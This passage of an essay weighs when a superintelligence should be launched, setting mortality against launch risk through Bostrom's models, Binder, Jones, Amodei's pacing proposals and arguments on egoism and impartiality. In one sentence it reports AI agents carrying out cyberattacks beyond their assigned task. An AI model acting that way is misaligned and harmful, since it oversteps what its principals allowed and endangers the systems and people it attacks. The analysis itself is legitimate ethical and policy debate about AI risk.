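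The rule is different if the risk falls in a straight line, by a fixed amount b each year. A person should then launch when 1 − r = b/h, or when the risk reaches zero if that comes first. With McAleese's figures, someone with a hazard of 2% should launch at once, despite the 50% risk. At 1.5% she should wait about 17 years, and at 1% the full 50 years. If the risk instead fell exponentially, from the same level and at the same initial speed, the person with a 1% hazard should wait only 20 years. The two curves are almost indistinguishable in the first few years, so people who agree on all of today's evidence could still disagree about the date by decades.

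### When ordinary years count

So far the calculation has treated the years before the transition as worthless, which is reasonable only if success brings a very long life. An appendix to Bostrom's paper gives a formula that counts both. If m is the yearly death rate after a successful transition, a person should launch when

r = (h − m) / (h + k)

As m approaches zero, this becomes the earlier rule. The table shows the results for the person with a 2% hazard, who can expect 50 more years if no transition comes. The launch risk and k are the same invented figures as before.

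| Expected years after a successful transition | Launch when the risk is | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | 16.7% | 1.8 years |
| 1,400 | 16.1% | 2.2 years |
| 300 | 13.9% | 3.6 years |
| 100 | 8.3% | 8.8 years |
| 60 | 2.8% | 20 years |
| 50 | never | no launch |

Williams's argument makes little difference to the preferred date if boredom takes three centuries to set in. Someone who expects to live about as long as Elina Makropulos would be justified in waiting only about a year and a half longer than someone who expects to live for 1,400 years. Anyone who expects to gain just a decade should be willing to wait much longer.

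A man with a 10% chance of dying each year expects to live only ten more years, so he has less to lose. He should launch at once even if success would only double that time.

Once ordinary years count, the chances of access and of remaining oneself also affect the preferred date again. If the 2% person expects 1,400 years after success but has only a one-in-fourteen chance of access, she can expect an average of 100 years after the transition, ignoring any ordinary life she would have without access. She should then wait about nine years instead of two.

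### Hazards that change

A constant hazard is unrealistic because real hazards rise with age. A constant 0.2% a year would imply an average of 500 more years of life without any transition. The rule still holds if h is the hazard at the time of the launch rather than today. If the hazard doubles every eight years (another invented figure), the low-risk person should wait between 12 and 13 years instead of 23, and the moderate-risk person about one year instead of 1.8. A young person who plans her wait using today's hazard will therefore want to launch well before the date she planned.

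Medicine could instead lengthen the preferred wait. If a treatment that did not depend on the transition permanently cut the moderate-risk person's hazard from 2% to 0.2%, her best wait would rise from 1.8 years to 23. Bostrom also thinks effective anti-ageing therapies could justify a much later launch. People who want the transition because they fear dying thus have a selfish reason to support ordinary research on ageing, and its success would make them less eager for an early launch.

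### Cryonics

Cryonics is the practice of preserving people at very low temperatures after their legal death, in the hope that later technology can revive them. A 1991 reply to Williams in the magazine *Cryonics* called him an apologist for death, though it acknowledged that he considered death an evil.

Let c be the chance that a person who dies before the transition will be revived after a successful one. Her chance of taking part is then

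[e^(−ht) + c(1 − e^(−ht))](1 − r)

The launch risk still applies to the whole expression, because a launch that kills everyone leaves nobody to revive her.

At first, cryonics reduces the risk a person takes by waiting a year from h to h(1 − c), where c is her chance of being revived. If c is 10%, a 2% risk counts as 1.8%. The risk falls further as time passes, because she is increasingly likely to be in storage already, where, by assumption, she faces no further danger. Nobody has ever been revived, so any value of c is a guess. A 10% chance of revival raises the moderate-risk person's best wait from 1.8 years to 2.8, and a 50% chance raises it to 8.7.

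That last figure is almost the same as the wait she should choose if she gave equal weight to herself and the long future. In both cases, about half of what she cares about will survive her death if the launch goes well. A selfish person who is confident in cryonics can therefore be as patient as a much less selfish person who doesn't plan to be preserved. But the high-risk person should still launch at once unless his chance of revival is above 75%.

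Preserved people could still be lost if the organisation storing them went bankrupt or lost power in a war. If someone in storage faces a 1% chance of such a failure each year, her best wait is about eight years. Before she died, when she faced a 10% chance of dying each year, she might have wanted to launch immediately.

The chance of revival also has to include the last condition of taking part. A patient who wakes with a healthy body but none of her memories has not clearly survived. On Parfit's view, there may be no definite answer to whether she is the same person, but how much of her psychology remains would still matter.

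### Selfish actors in a published model

The same trade-off appears in a model of AI deployment published on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2021, which Bostrom cites as Binder's. The only goal in the model is to maximise the chance that humanity survives and achieves its full potential. Humanity faces a background risk of extinction each year until it launches a superintelligence, which protects humanity from then on if the launch succeeds. Waiting is worthwhile until the yearly percentage gain in the chance of a safe launch falls to the background rate of extinction. When the launch risk falls exponentially, this gives r = h / (h + k), the same rule as for an individual, with humanity's hazard in place of the person's.

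In the model's main example, the launch risk falls by 10% of its current level each year and the background risk is 0.1% a year. Humanity should then launch when the launch risk has fallen to just under 1%. If the background risk never falls below some fixed level, humanity should eventually launch however dangerous the system is, because humanity would otherwise be certain to die out.

Binder also considered selfish actors, meaning those who care more about their own survival, or that of their ideals or descendants, than about humanity's. They face a larger hazard than humanity as a whole, so they will accept a greater launch risk. In one of his examples, a government threatened by nuclear war puts its own chance of destruction at 1% a year (an invented figure). It should launch at a risk of about 9%, roughly nine times what would be best for humanity. An elderly ruler deciding only for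 himself, with a hazard of 10% a year, would accept a risk of nearly 50%.

Binder concluded that spreading a safety technique could sometimes make extinction more likely. The technique might lower the launch risk enough for a selfish actor to accept it, yet leave it too high for humanity. This is a version of risk compensation, in which people respond to greater safety by taking more chances.

But a technique that reduces the launch risk does harm only if something would otherwise have stopped the selfish government from launching when it planned to. Suppose that the risk is 12%, and that without the technique the government would wait about three years and launch at just under 9%. If the technique cuts the risk to 8% today, the government launches today, and humanity faces a slightly smaller risk than it would have otherwise. However, a treaty due to take effect in two years might have prevented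 any launch until the risk was below 1%. In that case, the technique lets the government launch before the treaty applies, and humanity faces an 8% risk instead of one below 1%.

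## The interests of everyone now alive

A person can want an early transition without giving her own life special weight. The person-affecting view counts everyone now alive equally, and about 63 million of them die each year, so it can favour speed for the same reason that selfishness can.

The two views can also conflict. In the first example, a ten-year delay helped the 20-year-old but slightly hurt people now alive as a group. A selfish 20-year-old should therefore want the delay, while one who takes the person-affecting view should want to start now, giving up four percentage points of her own chance for the sake of older people.

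Some critics still find the person-affecting view monstrous. A reader of the forum version of Bostrom's 2026 paper compared it to the outlook of someone who doesn't mind killing others to avoid dying. The comparison is unfair, because the view counts every death that a failed launch would cause. Another reader pointed out that some very committed altruists hold the view because they doubt that creating happy people helps anyone.

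### Now or never

Bostrom starts with a choice between launching a superintelligence today and never launching one. He assumes that people now alive have an average of 40 years left, which is roughly the difference between global life expectancy at birth (about 73) and the median age (a little over 30). After a successful launch they would have 1,400. If x is the launch risk, launching increases life expectancy when

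(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true whenever x is below about 97%.

The limit depends on how much life people stand to gain. If ageing remained untreated and they could expect 60 years instead of 40, it would fall to 33%. Bostrom also gives a general formula that allows for quality of life:

x < 1 − (q0 × m1) / (q1 × m0)

Here m0 and m1 are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and q0 and q1 are the quality of life before and after. If life afterwards is twice as good, the 33% limit rises to 67%, but the 97% limit rises only to about 98.6%.

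These limits apply to the risk of extinction. Bostrom thinks it is far from certain that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would kill everyone, so the acceptable chance of building one could be even higher than these limits.

The model also assumes that every survivor gets the longer life. If only one survivor in a hundred had access to the treatments and the rest kept their 40 years, the average would be 53.6 years, and the limit would fall from 97% to about 25%.

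### Adding time

Bostrom's next model allows for a later launch, with the launch risk falling by a fixed percentage each year. It applies the one-person formula to the whole population, using an average death rate of 1 in 40 a year. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% of its current level each year, the best wait is just under nine years. The risk at launch is then 32%, and average life expectancy is 774 years, compared with 700 for an immediate launch.

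Safety work justifies the longest waits when it progresses at a moderate rate. With a starting risk of 80%, people should launch at once if the risk falls by only 0.1% a year, wait about 20 years if it falls by 3% a year, and wait less than two years if it falls by 90% a year.

Bostrom then adds three complications. One is pure time preference, or caring less about a year of life simply because it comes later. Discounting at his medium rate of 3% a year greatly reduces the value of distant centuries but hardly affects that of the next few years, so people have less to gain from a launch and should wait longer.

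The second is a better quality of life after the transition, which is a reason to launch sooner. But once the future is attractive enough, making it more attractive hardly changes the launch date, because people already care mostly about their chance of reaching it.

The third is that extra years may be worth less to someone who already has many. Drawing on studies in health economics, Bostrom assumes that the value of a life increases with its length raised to the power 0.74, after discounting and adjusting for quality. This makes people more cautious about risking the years they already expect.

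The table adds these complications one at a time. The figures follow from the formulas in Bostrom's appendices, assuming that launch risk falls by 10% of its current level each year.

| What counts | Highest acceptable risk, now or never | Best wait if risk starts at 20% | Best wait if risk starts at 50% | Best wait if risk starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life | 97% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
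| Plus 3% discounting | 44% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Plus life twice as good afterwards | 72% | none | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Plus diminishing value of extra years | 61% | 1 year | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Bostrom says that the complications do not overturn his basic result. This is fair for the waiting times, which change by at most five years from one row to the next. The now-or-never limit changes much more. Discounting alone cuts it from 97% to 44%, because the 97% figure assumes that people care as much about a year of life a thousand years from now as about next year.

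Discounting can also shorten the optimal wait. If life after the transition is twice as good and the launch risk starts at 50%, someone who doesn't discount should wait 9.2 years, while someone who discounts at 3% should wait only 6.7, because they value the better life less the later it comes.

A more serious problem is the death rate. At 1 in 40 a year, about 200 million people would die in the first year, more than three times the actual number. People have 40 years left on average, but most of them are fairly young, and their deaths will come mainly towards the end of that period. Bostrom's simplification therefore exaggerates the cost of a short delay. With the actual death rate of about 0.77%, the formula in the table's first row would recommend an immediate launch only at a risk of about 6% or less, instead of 19%. If the risk started at 20%, the best wait would be up to 11 years,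 not eight months. (It would be somewhat less than 11 because the death rate among people now alive will rise as they age.)

### Priority for the worse off

The calculations treat a year of life as equally important whoever gets it. Prioritarians think a benefit matters more if the recipient is worse off. Bostrom argues that this view favours an earlier launch, because people who are old, sick, poor or miserable have less to lose from a failure and less time to wait for better odds.

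Suppose a population has six 20-year-olds for every 70-year-old. With the ten-year delay in the first example, each 70-year-old loses about 20.5 percentage points and each 20-year-old gains about 4.2, or about 25 for the six together. The population should therefore wait if everyone's interests count equally. But if a 70-year-old's interests count one and a half times as much as a 20-year-old's, the 70-year-old's loss is equivalent to about 31 points, and the population should start now.

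Bostrom argues that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average, despite being younger, because life expectancy at birth there can be more than 25 years lower than in the richest countries. Their youth therefore does not, on his account, give them a reason to prefer a later date.

It is less obvious that old people are worse off than young people, because they have already had more life. Bostrom rejects counting past years in this way. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old with a genetic disease that will kill both at 30, and a single dose of a drug that would let one of them live to 50. He thinks the 10-year-old has no stronger claim to the drug.

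That seems right, but both of them would die at the same age without the drug, whereas a failed launch would kill some people at 10 and others at 90. Bostrom judges how badly off people are by what they can expect if nobody launches. Judged instead by how their life turns out, a child killed by a failed launch is worse off than almost anyone who dies of old age during a delay. Giving priority to the worst off could then be a reason to wait.

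### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

In the models so far, people can launch whenever they like and safety improves at a steady rate. Bostrom replaces both assumptions in a more elaborate model that separates the years before anyone can build a superintelligence from a deliberate pause between building it and deploying it fully.

Before that point, researchers can study only weaker systems. Afterwards, they can test the system itself under controlled conditions and use it in their work. Bostrom expects very rapid progress for a few weeks or months, fast progress for about a year, slower progress for several years, and very little after that.

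A example with invented rates shows why this favours hurrying first and pausing later. Suppose safety work reduces the launch risk by 5% a year before the system exists and by 50% in the first year afterwards. Ten years of early work would cut the risk by 40%, but about 22% of people would die in that time at Bostrom's death rate. A one-year pause after the system exists would halve the risk, and only 2.5% would die.

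In many of Bostrom's cases, the best pause lasts a few months or years. If people can also control how quickly they reach the capability, they should often speed up that stage and keep the pause. He sums up this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

The advice depends on the burst of progress being just as large if people hurry. If researchers need tools or theories from the earlier years to make good use of the real system, then hurrying makes the pause less valuable. The advice also requires that the system be safe to keep and study before anyone deploys it.

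During the pause, researchers could learn how dangerous the system is. In Bostrom's model, the system's initial risk is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. Researchers run a test each time their work has removed another fifth of the remaining risk, and the chance of failing a test equals the risk at the time. By the first test, the average risk is 40%. A pass lowers the estimate to about 24%, and a fail raises it to about 64%. People should therefore choose a policy rather than a fixed launch date, launching early if the tests go well and waiting if they go badly. This works only if whoever decides is willing to act on a bad result.

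Medicine could also change the advice. If a treatment would reduce age-related decline by 90% within five years, Bostrom thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years, because people would face less risk of dying in that time than they now face in ten. A forum reader complained that Bostrom never estimates the likelihood of such a treatment, which could change his conclusion considerably. Bostrom agreed that longevity medicine and cryonics would be good ways to lengthen the optimal wait, but he gave no probability for either.

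### How a pause could go wrong

Bostrom says that a real pause might differ from the one in his model. If it came too early, people might decide it had been pointless and refuse to pause again when it mattered. A national pause that exempted the armed forces could move the work into secret military programmes. Under an international ban, some countries might cheat, and enforcement could require a dangerous amount of central control. A pause could also create a hardware overhang.

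Bostrom finds one kind of pause relatively attractive, in which the leading developer uses its lead to do extra safety work. Such a pause needs no new regulator and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he puts the current lead at only a few months, so the pause could not last long.

A government moratorium or an international ban could last longer, but might also become permanent. Bostrom compares this danger to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. Even consistent people could postpone the launch forever if those deciding were always young and healthy enough to want to wait a few more decades.

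One reader thought that the model itself had this defect, because if the recommended delay is three years today, it would be three years again next year, when the average person again has 40 years left. But the recommended delay gets shorter as long as safety work continues, because the formula sets the launch for when the risk falls to a certain level, and a year of progress brings that level a year closer.

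### Killing most people to save the rest

In a footnote, Bostrom says that the launch risk could also stand for the expected fraction of the population that a launch would kill. On that reading, a forum reader objected by comparing a 97% chance that everyone dies with a plan to kill a random 97% of people so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Each person has the same chance of survival either way. The second option is better for the future, because the survivors can have children, yet almost everyone would call it an atrocity. The reader argued that anyone who cares at all about future people should therefore reject the first option too.

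Bostrom answered that he had never claimed a 97% risk was acceptable. His first model shows only that launching would raise life expectancy at any risk below that level, and it omits much that his later models include. He added that killing people by lottery may differ morally from allowing technological progress to continue. A lottery also produces extremely unequal outcomes, even if everyone starts with the same chance.

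The first answer is correct, and his later assumptions lower the limit to 61%. But as the reader pointed out, the objection also applies to smaller numbers. A launch at a 32% risk gives people the same odds of dying as killing 32% of them would, and few would agree to that either.

The distinction between killing and allowing death separates the launch from the lottery more clearly for some actors than for others. A government that permits research might only be allowing a risk. A company that switches on a system with a 32% chance of killing everyone is doing something much closer to running the lottery. The appeal to equality explains some of the horror at the lottery, but the launch would produce more equal outcomes only because a failed launch would kill everyone.

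### What living people want

People care about more than their own years of healthy life. Several forum readers objected that the calculation leaves out their wishes for their children to do well and for the world not to end. Bostrom replied that concern for relatives can favour a later or an earlier date, and in the paper he suggests these effects may roughly cancel out. He agreed that the wish for the world to continue would need a separate analysis, which he had set aside.

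This is a large omission even for someone who cares only about satisfying the preferences of people now alive. One critic proposed asking politicians how bad it would be if everybody became infertile but otherwise lived happily until they died, and expected practically all of them to call it a catastrophe. If only the welfare of existing people counted, it would be bad only to the extent that the news made them unhappy.

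A defender of the paper thought critics overstated this concern. He said that people are having fewer children than ever and that political debate is almost entirely about those already living. He also cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which participants did not find human extinction uniquely bad when asked in the most straightforward way. Bostrom added that governments spend much more on benefits for the present population than on the distant future, and often leave later generations with debt.

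This suggests that most people's concern for the future is weak compared with their concern for themselves and their families. But even a weak concern can change the launch date. In the earlier case, where the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, people willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for later generations could wait almost 22 years instead of nine. This would lower the risk at launch from 32% to 16%. They can wait this much longer because, near the date that is best for them, further delay reduces their life expectancy only slightly.

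The same critic argued that earlier generations, reasoning this way, would have gambled everything on slim chances of immortality. The first model justifies such a gamble only if the chance of success is at least 3%, which is higher than any real elixir offered. But if people in 1500 had found a potion with a 5% chance of giving everyone 1,400 years of life and a 95% chance of killing them all, then by that model's standard they should have drunk it, and nobody alive today would exist.

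### A partial analysis as advice

Bostrom said in the forum discussion that he would not endorse the person-affecting stance all things considered. He thought it might be one part of a more plausible view, or a caucus in a "moral parliament", an imaginary assembly where ethical theories hold seats according to how likely they are to be true. He said that his paper works out what one of these theories implies.

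A reader predicted that people would quote the surgery comparison and the harbour slogan as arguments for speed, then fall back on the paper's disclaimers when challenged. Bostrom found this plausible and said the same was true of much of his other writing. He did not think he was good at staying "on message".

Häggström was more critical. He called Bostrom's restriction to the person-affecting view a "deniability clause" and held him responsible for publishing this analysis first and leaving the impersonal one for a future that might never come. He also doubted that ordinary people would accept a 95% or even a 1% risk of dying in 2030 for the chance to live to 1,000, and he rejects the kind of paternalism that would override their wishes for their own good.

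Häggström mainly demanded informed consent. He conceded that requiring it from everyone would amount to a ban, but thought that a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds a superintelligence. The paper does not discuss consent, though Bostrom told a forum reader that one can analyse what would be good for people without settling who should decide. That distinction is reasonable, but it weakens the surgery comparison, because a heart patient can refuse the operation, whereas a launch would affect all eight billion people, including those who had refused.

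The defender mentioned above gives person-affecting views more weight than Bostrom does. He thinks that people should usually do what benefits the billions now alive or soon to be born, and that a moral theory under which those billions hardly matter is not worth taking seriously. In his view, a government that delayed a cure by stopping AI research would harm patients, as would someone who held a gun to a surgeon's head. An opponent replied that patients have no claim on discoveries nobody has made yet, so a delay would fail to help them but would not harm them.

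Even if the defender is right about harm, he still has to weigh the people who would die during a delay against the living people a launch might kill. He admitted that his case for speed depends largely on the risk being low. Someone who shares his ethics but puts the risk of a launch at 50% could reasonably want to wait.

### Growth, longer lives and extinction

In *The AI Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2024) compared the risk of extinction with a different benefit, economic growth, and asked when a society should continue rapid progress in AI and when it should stop. According to a summary of his talk at Princeton's Markus Academy (2023), the best choice in his first model is to use AI for 40 years, during which consumption grows by a factor of 55 and humanity runs a one-in-three chance of extinction.

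Those figures correspond to growth of about 10% a year and an extinction risk of about 1% a year. Jones assumed logarithmic utility, which means that each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare. A simplified version of the calculation gives the same answer. Suppose that welfare starts at 6 and rises by 0.1 with each year of growth, and that a planner chooses the number of years T to maximise

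e^(−0.01T) × (6 + 0.1T)

Each additional year adds 0.1 to welfare and puts 1% of the total at risk. The planner should stop when that 1% equals 0.1, which happens after 40 years, when welfare reaches 10. People who are already rich gain less from further growth and have more to lose. If the value of extra consumption falls faster than logarithmic utility implies, they should stop sooner.

The prospect of longer lives makes people much more willing to take the risk. SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, quotes Jones as saying that halving mortality raises the acceptable existential risk "from 4 percent to 25 percent or even more". A rich person may have little use for more consumption but still want more years to enjoy what he has.

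Halving the death rate doubles life expectancy, so someone who cared only about expected years would accept a risk of up to 50%. Discounting lowers this limit. If the death rate and the discount rate are both 1%, for example, halving the death rate raises the discounted value of life from 50 to about 67 years, and the limit falls to 25%. Bostrom's limit of 97% is higher because he multiplies life expectancy by 35 and, in his first model, does not discount.

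Jones assumes that risk accumulates for as long as society uses the AI, so a cautious planner in his first model stops using it early. Bostrom places all the risk at launch, so a cautious planner in his model delays the launch. Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (2024) extended Jones's work to include pauses that improve safety. In August 2025 Houlden reported an error in the original code and said that, with the code corrected, some pauses were optimal.

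### "An extra year or two"

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for slower progress in AI capabilities, though he also gave personal reasons for wanting the benefits soon. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he survived an early-stage cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. He believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, but has become convinced that safety work needs more time to keep up.

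The Indian Express's *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes the co-founder's estimate that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could "greatly reduce the risk". He wants to pace development, not halt it, through independent evaluators inside each company, agreed limits among companies in democratic countries, and then an attempt at global coordination.

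If this postponed the transition by two years, about 126 million people, or 1.5% of those now alive, would die in the meantime. The delay would not be responsible for all of these deaths, since no technology would save everyone. Even if it were, reducing the launch risk from 20% to 18.8% would be enough to give the average living person the same chance of taking part as they would have without the delay. If Amodei's "greatly" meant a reduction from 20% to 10%, the delay would be worth as much to people now alive as saving about 700 million of them. Someone who thinks the risk is already below 1.5% should reject the delay, because even removing all the danger would not make up for the deaths.

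Bostrom prefers the extra time to come late, when researchers have the real system to study. Amodei wants it before models reach critical levels, and he calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". If he is right, researchers may already be able to make some of the rapid progress that Bostrom expects from studying a finished superintelligence.

Waiting until the last stage also assumes that an AI does little damage before its developers deploy it. Amodei was concerned partly because of an episode involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which AI agents carried out cyberattacks beyond their assigned task.

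In a second essay, published at the end of November 2026, Amodei offered a first step. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making future models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thought this almost not worth commenting on. He supposed that six more generations of models might be enough to reach dangerous capabilities, in which case the waiting periods would add up to 12 weeks. If they delayed the transition by that long, about 14.5 million people would die during the delay. Reducing a 20% launch risk by about a seventh of a percentage point would compensate for those deaths.

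Lifland (2026) argued in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small would take many years and probably require an agreement with China, because the American lead is much shorter than that. The person-affecting view can support a slowdown of this length. Suppose two years of work would cut the launch risk from 20% to 10%, while ten years would cut it to 1%. At the present death rate, the average living person's chance of taking part would be about 89% with the short delay and 92% with the long one.

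For someone with a 10% chance of dying each year, the two-year delay would lower his chance of survival from 80% to about 73%, and the ten-year delay would lower it to about 35%. If he takes the person-affecting view, he should still accept the ten-year delay.

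## Impartial objections and the size of the future

The person-affecting view can require a selfish man to give up more than half of his own chance for the sake of other living people. The impersonal view goes further because it also counts everyone who might live later. Some critics of self-interest rely on how many future people there could be, which may be a great many. Others deny that a person may favour himself, however few people are affected.

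### Ten million years for one percentage point

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated what humanity loses by developing slowly, if every possible life counts. He assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies that includes our own, contains about 10¹³ stars. Very advanced technology might extract 10⁴² computing operations per second from each star, and simulating a human brain might take 10¹⁷. The supercluster could then support about 10³⁸ human minds at a time. If each mind lives for a century, every second of delay in colonising the supercluster means about 10²⁹ fewer lives. For readers who doubt that a simulated person is possible, he repeated the calculation with 10 billion biological humans around each star, and the loss was still more than ten trillion lives a second.

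This looks like an overwhelming argument for haste, but Bostrom drew the opposite conclusion. His reasoning is roughly:

1. A future life counts as much as a present one.
2. If humanity survives, its future could last for billions of years.
3. A delay costs only the time it takes, whereas extinction costs the whole future.
4. So even a small reduction in the risk of extinction is worth a very long delay.

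In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), Nick Bostrom calculated that, for a utilitarian, reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years, because galaxies last for billions of years and 1% of one billion is 10 million. He concluded that utilitarians should make reducing existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four".

Counting future people greatly changes the choice of launch date. If the launch risk is 20%, the average person now alive gains from a one-year delay only if it cuts the risk by at least 0.6 percentage points. For someone who counts a billion years of future people, a cut of less than a ten-millionth of a percentage point is enough to justify the same delay.

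Nobody should wait 10 million years, though. Bostrom's comparison assumes that nothing else destroys humanity in the meantime. Even if asteroids and supervolcanoes were the only dangers, at one chance in a million per year, humanity would have about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting that long. The best wait for the long future in the earlier table was 53 years because of the danger of waiting, since the time lost hardly matters.

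Bostrom's advice to people who count only existing lives was less definite. If none of the six billion people alive when he wrote lived to benefit from colonisation, extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of them. He considered that a disaster on the same broad scale as poverty, hunger and disease, so preventing it would be very important but would not outweigh everything else.

However, Bostrom thought it would be overconfident to put the chance that some living people will benefit below 1%. A 1% chance of a billion good years is worth 10 million years in expectation, so even for a sceptic this possibility could dominate the calculation. He admitted that more resources might add little to a person's welfare, since Bill Gates doesn't seem much better off than many people of modest means, but future resources might buy longer lives and greater mental powers. People who count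 only existing lives would then need both humanity and themselves to survive. Bostrom said they should balance the risk of dying of old age against the risk of dying in a catastrophe, and he carried out that calculation in 2026.

### Do possible people have a claim?

One reply is that people who are never born lose nothing and so have no complaint. Delay would also change who meets whom and when they have children, and therefore who is born. Safety work thus mainly makes it more likely that somebody will be alive in 2300, and does little to rescue particular people.

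In *Staking our future*, Mogensen (2019) questions whether anyone has a duty to maximise future well-being when no one has a competing claim. A woman who waits a few years to have a child may have a happier one than she would have had earlier, but she isn't obliged to wait. If that is right, a person could agree with Bostrom that a longer future would be better and still deny that anyone must bring it about.

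Defenders of the far future have an answer that does not depend on creating more people. According to Southan (2022), *Summary of Andreas Mogensen, 'Staking our future'*, Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill argue that if there will be many future people anyway, we can also improve their lives. *Moral demands and the far future* (Mogensen, 2020) applies a similar argument to the "Axiological Asymmetry", the view that adding a happy person makes the world neither better nor worse, but adding a person whose life is not worth living makes it worse.

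If a billion people are alive at any time for the next billion years, about 10¹⁶ people will live in total. Tay-Sachs disease, which kills infants after great suffering, affects about 1 in 320,000 newborns in the United States. At that rate, more than 30 billion future children would have it. Reducing the rate by a ten-thousandth of a percentage point would spare about ten billion of them, more than the number of people now alive.

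This is a good reason to care about the far future, but it doesn't restore Bostrom's argument for delay. Someone who accepts the Asymmetry can regret what a launch that kills everybody does to the living, but cannot count the happy people who never exist as a loss, and has to count the sick children who never exist as a gain. Mogensen himself points out that reducing the risk of extinction increases the expected number of lives not worth living. The Asymmetry could support a delay that made terrible suffering after the transition less likely, but not one that only made survival more likely.

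### When the estimates are guesses

Another reply is that nobody knows how long humanity will last or whether it can colonise anything. Bostrom's figures could easily be wrong by many orders of magnitude, but the argument for waiting can hold despite very large errors. Suppose that humanity will die out T years from now if the launch does not kill it first, and that only the years after the launch count. With the ten-year delay from the first example, starting now is worth 0.80 × T years and waiting is worth 0.85 × (T − 10). Waiting is better if T is more than 170. A person who counts future lives equally can therefore favour waiting without assuming that humanity will colonise galaxies or even last a thousand years.

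Uncertainty about the effects of delay is much more damaging to the case for it. A delay could make things worse, as Yudkowsky once feared. If it is as likely to raise the launch risk by five percentage points as to lower it by five, its expected effect on the risk is zero, and so is the expected number of lives saved, even with 10¹⁶ lives at stake.

But suppose someone thinks it 51% likely that the delay will help and 49% likely that it will do equal harm. The expected reduction in risk is a tenth of a percentage point, which corresponds to ten trillion future lives. At the present rate, about 630 million people die in ten years. The expected benefit, based on only a slight hunch, would outweigh all of those deaths even if the delay caused every one. Some people will accept this result, while others will conclude that expected value is a poor guide when so much depends on an opinion that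 a single news story could reverse. Mogensen leaves open whether anyone can be confident enough about affecting the far future, and refers readers to Christian Tarsney's defence of the claim that they can.

### Favouring one person

Impartial critics do not need large numbers if it is wrong to favour oneself at all. The American philosopher James Rachels, in *What Would a Satisfactory Moral Theory Be Like?*, compared egoism to racism. A racist counts the interests of other races for less, although no general difference between the races justifies it. Rachels thought that this was an offence against morality because it was first an offence against reason, and that the same was true of egoism. His argument has three premises:

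1. It is unreasonable to treat people differently unless some relevant difference between them justifies it.
2. An egoist treats his own interests as more important than everyone else's.
3. No difference between the egoist and everyone else justifies this, since other people also suffer and also want to live.

The egoist's best reply is to reject the third premise by appealing to the separateness of persons, as Sidgwick did. A toothache hurts only the person who has it, and a stranger's pleasure cannot compensate them for it. The egoist does not have to claim to be special, because ethical egoism tells everyone else to look after themselves too.

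Treating everyone alike is not enough to justify egoism, since a doctrine that told the members of every race to favour their own would also treat everyone alike and would still be objectionable. The egoist therefore has to rely on the separateness of persons. Separateness explains why a person might have some reason to relieve his own toothache that other people lack, but not why a stranger's toothache, which hurts just as much, should give him no reason at all. Rachels's argument works quite well against pure egoism, but it has less force against partial selfishness, which needs only to justify giving one's own interests a little more weight.

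According to a chapter summary from Oxford University Press, Rachels conceded that egoism could not be logically refuted. He argued that most people value human welfare for its own sake and need no further reason to help, but that philosophical argument can do nothing more to persuade somebody who truly does not care how his actions affect others. His son Stuart Rachels (2002), in *Nagelian arguments against egoism*, called egoism a wicked doctrine that is "wickedly hard to refute". According to egoism, the fact that torture would make you suffer is not in itself a reason for me not to torture you.

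Stuart Rachels tested several arguments drawn from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who thought that a reason to end one person's pain is a reason for everyone. One begins with the idea that my pain seems bad to me when I reflect on it, even if I ignore the fact that it is mine. If it is bad regardless of whose it is, your pain should be bad in the same way. An egoist can answer that he cannot separate a pain's badness from its being his, because he only ever feels his own pain. Perhaps that is true, but he can surely believe that a pain is bad without feeling it, as he does when he dreads an operation next month.

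### The point of view of the universe

Sidgwick argued for impartiality from what he called the point of view of the universe. Utilitarianism.net's *Henry Sidgwick* reprints his claim that, from this point of view, one person's good is no more important than another's. He added that a rational being should aim at good in general, not just a part of it. It follows that each person should care about anyone else's good as much as his own, unless he can do less about it or is less sure of success. In *The Methods of Ethics*, Sidgwick (1907) extended this concern to every being capable of pleasure and pain whose feelings our conduct affects. He also thought that a person's happiness matters no less because it lies in the future.

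An egoist will object that this assumes what it is supposed to prove. The universe has no point of view, and someone who asks only what is good for himself has not agreed to adopt one. Sidgwick accepted much of this. He thought his argument could persuade an egoist who claimed that his own happiness was good in itself, since other people's happiness would then be good in the same way, but not an egoist who said only that he ought to pursue his own happiness. Sidgwick was left with his dualism partly because he conceded this.

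Avoiding Sidgwick's argument makes it harder to persuade others. Suppose the 70-year-old tells a public meeting that the transition should start now because his life is valuable. Sidgwick's argument then applies, because everyone else at the meeting can appeal to the same kind of value. If he says instead that starting now would be good for him, Sidgwick cannot refute him, but his claim gives the 20-year-old no reason to agree.

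### "I" and "now"

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit tried to show that self-interest is unstable even as a guide for one person. He examined the self-interest theory, which holds that each person has most reason to do whatever would be best for himself over his whole life. This theory is neutral between times but not between persons. Under it, a 30-year-old must take account of his needs at 80 even if he does not care about them yet, but he can ignore a stranger's needs if he does not care about them.

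Parfit's argument against combining these attitudes goes like this:

1. The self-interest theorist rejects neutrality between persons on the ground that a reason can depend on *who* somebody is.
2. Someone who acts only on his present aims can reject neutrality between times on the ground that a reason can depend on *when* it is.
3. "I" and "now" are alike in the relevant way, so whatever justifies the one rejection also seems to justify the other.
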